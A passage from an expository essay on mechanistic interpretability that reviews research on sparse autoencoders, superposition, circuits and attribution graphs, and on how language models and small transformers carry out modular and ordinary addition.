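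The first neuron's value changes with all three topics and the second neuron's with two of them, so neither neuron stands for a single topic. Later layers can still recover the topic by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each topic's direction and replacing negative results with zero. For a text about cooking, the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only cooking registers. A text about both cooking and chess gives the sum of their vectors, $(0.5, 0.87)$, and each of the two topics registers at half strength. If a text covers all three topics equally, the vectors cancel and no topic registers. The arrangement works well as long as the topics rarely occur together.

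In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks do this on a large scale, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and $m$ is much larger than $n$. The strengths $a_j$ are never negative and are mostly zero, because a piece of text involves few of the things a model can represent. The features also interfere less than in the example, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions.

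If the hypothesis is right, neurons respond to unrelated things because they are the wrong unit of analysis. Researchers then need to recover the directions and their strengths from $x$ alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of this kind. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, and its decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation vector:

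$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The direction $d_j$ is the SAE's estimate of a true feature direction, and the full set of directions is its dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} z_j$$

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

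The example with three topics shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each leaves the vector unchanged. The strengths $(1, 0, 0)$ reproduce the cooking vector, but so do $(2, 1, 1)$ and infinitely many others. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the description that uses only the cooking direction. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

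Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each SAE had a dictionary of 73,728 features for activation vectors with 2,304 entries, and used between 80 and 320 features per token on average. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one processor, and the tokens did not need to be labelled.

Researchers work out what the features stand for afterwards, by reading the passages in which each feature is most active and writing a short description. There are far too many features to do this by hand, so they usually give the job to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues showed a model up to 15 passages per feature and asked for a label. They then gave the label and 100 new passages to a second copy of the model and asked it to identify the passages in which the feature was active. The feature was active in half of them, so guessing would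 score 0.5. A low score can mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the label is bad, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes tests that need no label.

The best-known labelled feature is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for this model. The bridge feature was active when a text mentioned the bridge, in English or in several other languages, and also when the model received a picture of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. They then held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, which amounts to adding a large multiple of its direction to the activations. When asked about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which brought up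 the bridge in response to almost anything.

The label therefore predicted both when the feature would be active and what it would do, which is better evidence than a probe alone provides. But the researchers had set the feature's activation far outside its normal range, so the result shows only that this direction can make the model write about the bridge. The model's own computation might still divide the subject into different concepts.

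### Dictionaries of different sizes

If features are the network's own units, a larger dictionary should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one had no room for. In early work, however, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary, with one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This might only mean that a larger dictionary is more detailed.

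In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary could be the right one. They required the right units to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Then they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the feature added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the feature duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had.

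Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, predicted the outcome fairly well. Features from the larger dictionary mostly reduced the error if their similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. By that standard, small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

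Large dictionaries had the opposite problem. Some of their features combined several features from a smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only the blue-square feature. This makes the description sparser without adding any information.

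To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their large dictionaries. It described each direction using about four of its 2,304 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given the labels of the parts picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a small dictionary.

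The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so Einstein's feature may contain something these parts leave out. It is also debatable whether a concept has to be indivisible. Some facts, such as Einstein's year of birth, are true of him and not of German scientists in general, and a model that answers questions about them needs a state specific to him. The colour example is more worrying, because a feature for blue squares could appear in the dictionary even if the network always handled colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable if an SAE is a tool, but it means giving up the claim that its features are the network's own units.

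### The same dictionary, trained again

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

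On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Roughly 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Defenders of SAEs can point out that the unstable features matter less. These features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the damaged reconstruction back into the model.

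Even among the unstable features, the directions from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not random. This can happen because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. One SAE may learn three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the example with three topics, and another may learn the same three turned by 60 degrees. Each direction then has a similarity of only 0.5 to the nearest one in the other set, so no features match, even though either set can describe every point in the plane.

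To check that SAEs behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs with different starting values found almost all of the other 80 every time, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. By their measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, or more than 450, so finding the same region again narrows down the features only a little. They caution that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises in this way.

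Changing the method can make features more stable. SAEs with the simple penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly starting from them. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and about as accurate. A feature that reappears across runs is less likely to be an accident of one of them, although every run could share the same bias, such as a tendency to merge colours with shapes.

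### Features in random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread, and in others they kept the token vectors and randomised the rest. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they ran the trained models but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

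They trained SAEs on all of these and had a language model label 100 features from each. To score a label, they marked words in new passages and asked the model which marks correctly showed where the feature was active. The control scored close to chance. The random networks scored much higher, and in the larger models they scored about the same as the trained networks.

A random network can contain features with a clear meaning because its input already has structure. If an input vector is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

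$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

which is a sum of the same number of features with the same strengths, only in new directions. Nonlinear steps complicate this, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues the structure survived them too. A feature of a random network may therefore simply detect a word. One feature of an untrained Pythia model was active on "trainers", whether the passage was about coaches, simulators or running shoes. That is easy to label and has nothing to do with what training teaches a model.

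Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Average label scores don't capture this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained models lack meaningful features. Trained and random networks also differ in how stable their features are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from one run to the next, although their labels could still score well.

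Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. Their labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of whether one feature can detect a concept such as the sentiment of a review, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On a test of editing, in which researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

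The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because changing the directions "a little" still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. That is a strong resemblance in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close to zero. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAEs did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and at editing (around 0.6). They remained good at detecting concepts, but with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

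Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, some much more common than others, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%, mostly the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while another popular design found 3 out of 3,200. An SAE can therefore describe activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. Chanin audited the standard collection of benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found other faults, and concluded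 that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

### Curves, roles and fillers

Some of these difficulties may arise because SAEs assume that every concept is a single direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together place the names of the weekdays around a circle. If Monday is day 0, an ideal version would put day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

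Moving on by one day is then a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which takes Sunday back to Monday. The whole circle is the unit that explains this. An SAE has to cover it with separate directions, and could use three broad ones or seven narrow ones, starting anywhere. Dictionaries of different sizes would then split the circle differently, and so might two runs of the same size. Usha Bhalla and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026 about concepts that form manifolds, the general term for curves and smooth surfaces of any dimension. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, several sets of SAE features can describe such a concept equally well, so we should expect different seeds to give different features.

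A sum of features also doesn't show how they combine. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so adding up the features for those words would give the same result for both. An SAE can have separate features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but then nothing in the dictionary shows that both involve actors.

In August 2026 Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argued for an older idea from cognitive science, the tensor product representation. It has one vector for each *filler*, such as "actor", and one for each *role*, such as "subject". To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, it multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers, and then adds the tables for all the pairs:

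$$\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Let "actor" be $(1,2)$, "chef" $(3,1)$, "subject" $(1,0)$ and "object" $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by the "subject" vector gives its first column, which is the filler for the subject. The vector for "actor" is the same whichever role it has.

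Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to the activations of six recent models processing sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for more than 90% of the variance in three models designed to produce one vector per sentence, and for more than 60% in three ordinary language models. They then calculated the weights of an SAE from the fitted formula, without training one. Its features picked out combinations such as "actor as subject" with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 73–98% for trained TopK SAEs, which were not given the combinations in advance. They also used the formula to predict how the activations for two sentences would differ. Patching with the predicted difference changed the models' answers almost exactly as ordinary activation patching did.

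This suggests that SAE features may be built from simpler parts, and it explains how features that an SAE lists separately can be related. But Zhang and McCoy specified the roles and fillers by hand, for sentences that all shared one structure, so they still named the concepts in advance. They note that earlier work learned the roles from data. Ordinary text would be a harder test, because its sentences vary in structure and nobody has a complete list of the roles a language model might use.

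## Can the algorithm a network has learned be recovered?

Researchers need an algorithm to explain how a model identified "actor" as the subject of a sentence, because an activation vector that binds the word to that role doesn't show how the binding was computed. An algorithm is a set of operations in a definite order, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. Finding one is the algorithmic half of the work that Davies and Khakzar describe.

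A claim about an algorithm leads to predictions that a claim about representations doesn't. In the earlier example of 36 + 59, researchers might find a state in the model that represents the last digits, 6 and 9. The model would need this state whether it adds column by column or combines a last digit with a rough estimate of the total. But if the researchers changed the state to represent 1 and 2, the two methods should give different answers. A model that adds column by column should write 3, carry nothing and add 3 to 5, which gives 83. A model that uses an estimate would still have a total of about 95, so it should answer 93, the nearest number that ends in 3.

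The two procedures should also produce different errors. Forgetting to carry makes an answer 10 too low, and can happen only when there is something to carry. An estimate that is off by a little more than 5 can make the answer 10 too high or 10 too low, with or without a carry.

### The induction circuit

Researchers usually look for an algorithm in a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$, whose nodes $V$ are neurons and whose edges $E$ are weighted connections. A circuit is then a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ that carries out one coherent computation. In transformers, the nodes are often larger parts, such as attention heads.

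An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with vectors called keys, one for each position it can read from. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Explaining a head therefore requires explaining both which positions it reads from and what it copies from them.

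The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in transformers with only two layers. If a text contains the name "Lena Marsh" and later the word "Lena", the circuit predicts "Marsh" in three steps:

1. At every position, a head in an early layer copies in the identity of the previous token. The residual stream at "Marsh" now contains the information that "Lena" came just before.
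2. At the second "Lena", a head in a later layer looks for a position that came just after "Lena", and finds "Marsh".
3. The later head copies "Marsh" to the current position, which raises the score of that token.

The order matters because the later head uses information that the early head wrote to determine which tokens to attend to. Disabling the early head should therefore make the later head attend to the wrong tokens, even though the later head itself is unchanged. The circuit should also be able to continue a random string of tokens that never appeared in training, provided the string occurs twice in the prompt. Both predictions hold in small models.

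In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that induction heads appear during a short stretch of training, when models also abruptly get better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for most of this ability, known as in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, but their evidence for larger models was mostly that the two changes happened together.

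### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered an algorithm in much more detail. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to get nearly all of the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

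The network they examined places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and $k$, the frequency, is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers go round the circle. It stores the position as a cosine and a sine. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

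It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

An ordinary clock face, which works modulo 12, is small enough to do this by hand. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the 9 is at 270° and the 5 at 150°:

$$\cos 270° = 0, \quad \sin 270° = -1, \quad \cos 150° = -0.87, \quad \sin 150° = 0.5$$

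The cosine of the sum is $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the sine is $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. The candidate 2 scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.87 \times 0.87 = 1$. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The two angles add up to 420°, which is the same place on the circle as 60°, so the calculation doesn't need a step that subtracts 12.

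With 113 numbers on one circle, the second-best answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The network avoids this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. Each frequency puts different numbers next to the right answer, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five. If the five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and a candidate one too high would total about −2.

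The evidence comes from several parts of the network. The vectors the network learned for the numbers contain only six noticeable frequencies, five of which are used by later parts. The weights that turn the feed-forward layer's activations into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used these weights to find ten directions in the activations that should carry $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ for each of the five frequencies, and these formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance along them. A simple formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the layer's 512 neurons.

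Patterns like these might be by-products of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the error, already tiny, fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. The 70% drop is the most informative result, because removing the rest of the scores should have done some harm if the network had also relied on another method.

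Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to explain the grokking. They went back to copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each performed with only the five frequencies and without them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular algorithm, while its error on new pairs hardly changed. It got the new pairs right only when it lost the memorised answers, under a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The test results alone would have shown a sudden leap, although most of the learning had already happened. These measurements require the five frequencies, which nobody knows before training ends, and they can't predict when the leap will come.

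### The pizza algorithm

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and were always right, but only the standard one used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

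The network with fixed attention uses what they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the average of the two positions, which is a point inside the circle. For 9 + 5 on the clock face, the average of $(0, -1)$ and $(-0.87, 0.5)$ is $(-0.43, -0.25)$. This point is at 210°, halfway between the two numbers, so the network has to double the angle to get the answer: 420°, or 60°, which is 2 again. It can do this with absolute values alone, because for any angle $t$

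$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

Here that gives $0.43 - 0.25 = 0.18$ for the cosine, and a similar formula gives 0.35 for the sine. The point $(0.18, 0.35)$ is at about 63°, closer to 2 than to any other hour. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the input, which attention makes possible, while an ordinary feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values.

The average is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, and this weakens the score:

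$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The sums 7 + 7 and 9 + 5 both give 2 on the clock face. The Clock gives the answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. For 9 + 3, the average is exactly at the centre, so the Pizza can't determine the answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 33% of sums right. With three it got 91%, while the standard network got all of them right with three.

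This suggested a way to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues take the score of the right answer for every pair and calculate

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread among all pairs}}$$

They call $q$ *distance irrelevance*. It is low if the score depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. As a second check, they compared how small changes to each number's vector affect the scores. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so changing either one has the same effect. The similarity of the two effects was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the standard one.

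The two networks gave the same answers, but $q$ can be computed from the output scores alone, so anyone who could see those scores could have told the networks apart. Zhong and colleagues noticed the pattern in the scores before they had worked out the Pizza, and took it as a sign that the Clock was the wrong explanation.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. More attention led to the Clock and less to the Pizza, usually with a sharp change in between, and some networks may mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and roughly a tenth of the networks with more layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the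 Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm.

### From addition to multiplication

Modular multiplication long looked less tidy. Networks learn it, but researchers who searched for frequencies found all of them at once, which suggested an algorithm that would be hard to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. If the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are

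$$3^0 = 1,\quad 3^1 = 3,\quad 3^2 = 2,\quad 3^3 = 6,\quad 3^4 = 4,\quad 3^5 = 5$$

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7, one can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 and 4. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 7 counts as 1, and the answer is $3^1 = 3$, which matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the paper lists the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to add exponents the way one adds hours on a clock. As with the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello, the network's method looked complicated until someone found the right description of its inputs.

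*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the method to predict that, if memorising delays generalisation, a network whose design restricts it mostly to circles should generalise without the delay. The paper reports faster learning for addition and also tests multiplication.

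These networks only do modular arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a one-layer network, and they warned that larger models would require automated methods. Language models have many layers, each with thousands of uses, so researchers must first find the parts that matter for a particular answer.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for doing this, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. It builds on the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rewriting a layer's activations, it imitates what the feed-forward layers do. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, reads the residual stream at each layer and computes the strengths of a large number of features, most of which are zero. From these it predicts the output of the feed-forward part at that layer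 and at all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output at layer $\ell$.

Replacing the real feed-forward layers with these predictions gives a *replacement model*, which roughly copies the original. For a small language model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the remaining error back in at every layer and keep the attention pattern fixed as it was in the original. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may use a different method.

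Fixing these things also makes the effect of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, and the input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. The attribution graph has the features as nodes and these contributions as edges. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers cut it down to the parts that affect the output most, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group related features by hand and test the result by altering the features in the original model.

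Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". So Texas was an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

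In another example, the model prepared a rhyme well before writing it. When it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Altering these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but altering them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

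"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. It reports that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One gap arises because the method holds attention patterns fixed. A graph therefore shows which information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to the first position, which is the main thing to explain in the induction circuit.

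### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains separate paths that join at the end. On one path, features for the approximate size of the numbers lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a total near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to one for totals ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of intermediate precision.

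The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model can't do without such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" received its input directly from the two numbers, with $u(a)$ from the first and $v(b)$ from the second. Then

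$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

A feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and features for particular combinations of digits provide one.

When the researchers reversed the feature for numbers that end in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. This answer doesn't distinguish separate paths from column addition, which would also give 98 because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The model's internal features provide better evidence for separate paths. The features for the rough total hardly changed, and reversing the features for rough size didn't affect those for the last digit. In column addition, the tens depend on the carry from the last digits. Reversing the feature for numbers that end in 9 gave 91, which has no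 simple explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The model also uses the same table entry in text that contains no written sum, where a memorised answer to 36 + 59 would not help. The entry was active in an astronomical table, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

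Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The reply is right that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add because training favoured whatever weight changes produced the right token, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation.

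The example is a single sum, and the model answered it before explaining anything. If a model writes out the steps first, its later tokens can depend on them, so the written steps may be part of the calculation.

### Rules of thumb and rotating numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied arithmetic in four openly available models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find the parts that mattered, then replaced the activations of everything else with averages. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on problems the full model gets right. Its few attention heads mostly moved information about the numbers and the operator to the equals sign's position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer, and about 200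 neurons in each of these layers were enough to do this.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, for example, or lies in a certain range. Each rule fits many answers, but together they raise the score of 158 the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29%, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems less.

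The account does less well at predicting errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems the model got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also note that they chose the types of rule themselves, so the list may reflect what people find natural.

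*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about GPT-J and two similar models. It finds that GPT-J represents each number up to 99 by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 95 and all other numbers ending in 5 are.

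To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced the model's activation for a number with an idealised helix. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They also found a helix for the total at the equals sign. By their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the total, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

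Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for the total as compelling evidence that the models use the Clock. The helix is good evidence about what the models represent, but it does not single out the Clock, because the Pizza also produces the cosine and sine of the total, and a table of digit pairs could too. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions worked better than the helix.

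All three accounts involve the last digit and the approximate size of the total, and Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as largely the same as the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. The accounts differ on how general the operations are. If a model rotates numbers on a circle, damaging that operation should affect sums with any last digits, whereas if it looks up pairs of digits, damaging the entry for 6 and 9 could leave the sum of 2 and 3 intact. Switching off individual rules did the most harm where the rule applied, which favours the lookup account. But many neurons that each cover part of the range could together carry out a rotation, as many short straight lines can approximate a circle.

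The experiments on GPT-J and Llama3-8B used only numbers small enough to fit into one token, such as 59. Schoolbook addition works on separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models that process one digit at a time may have learned a different method.

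## Is there one correct description of what a network computes?

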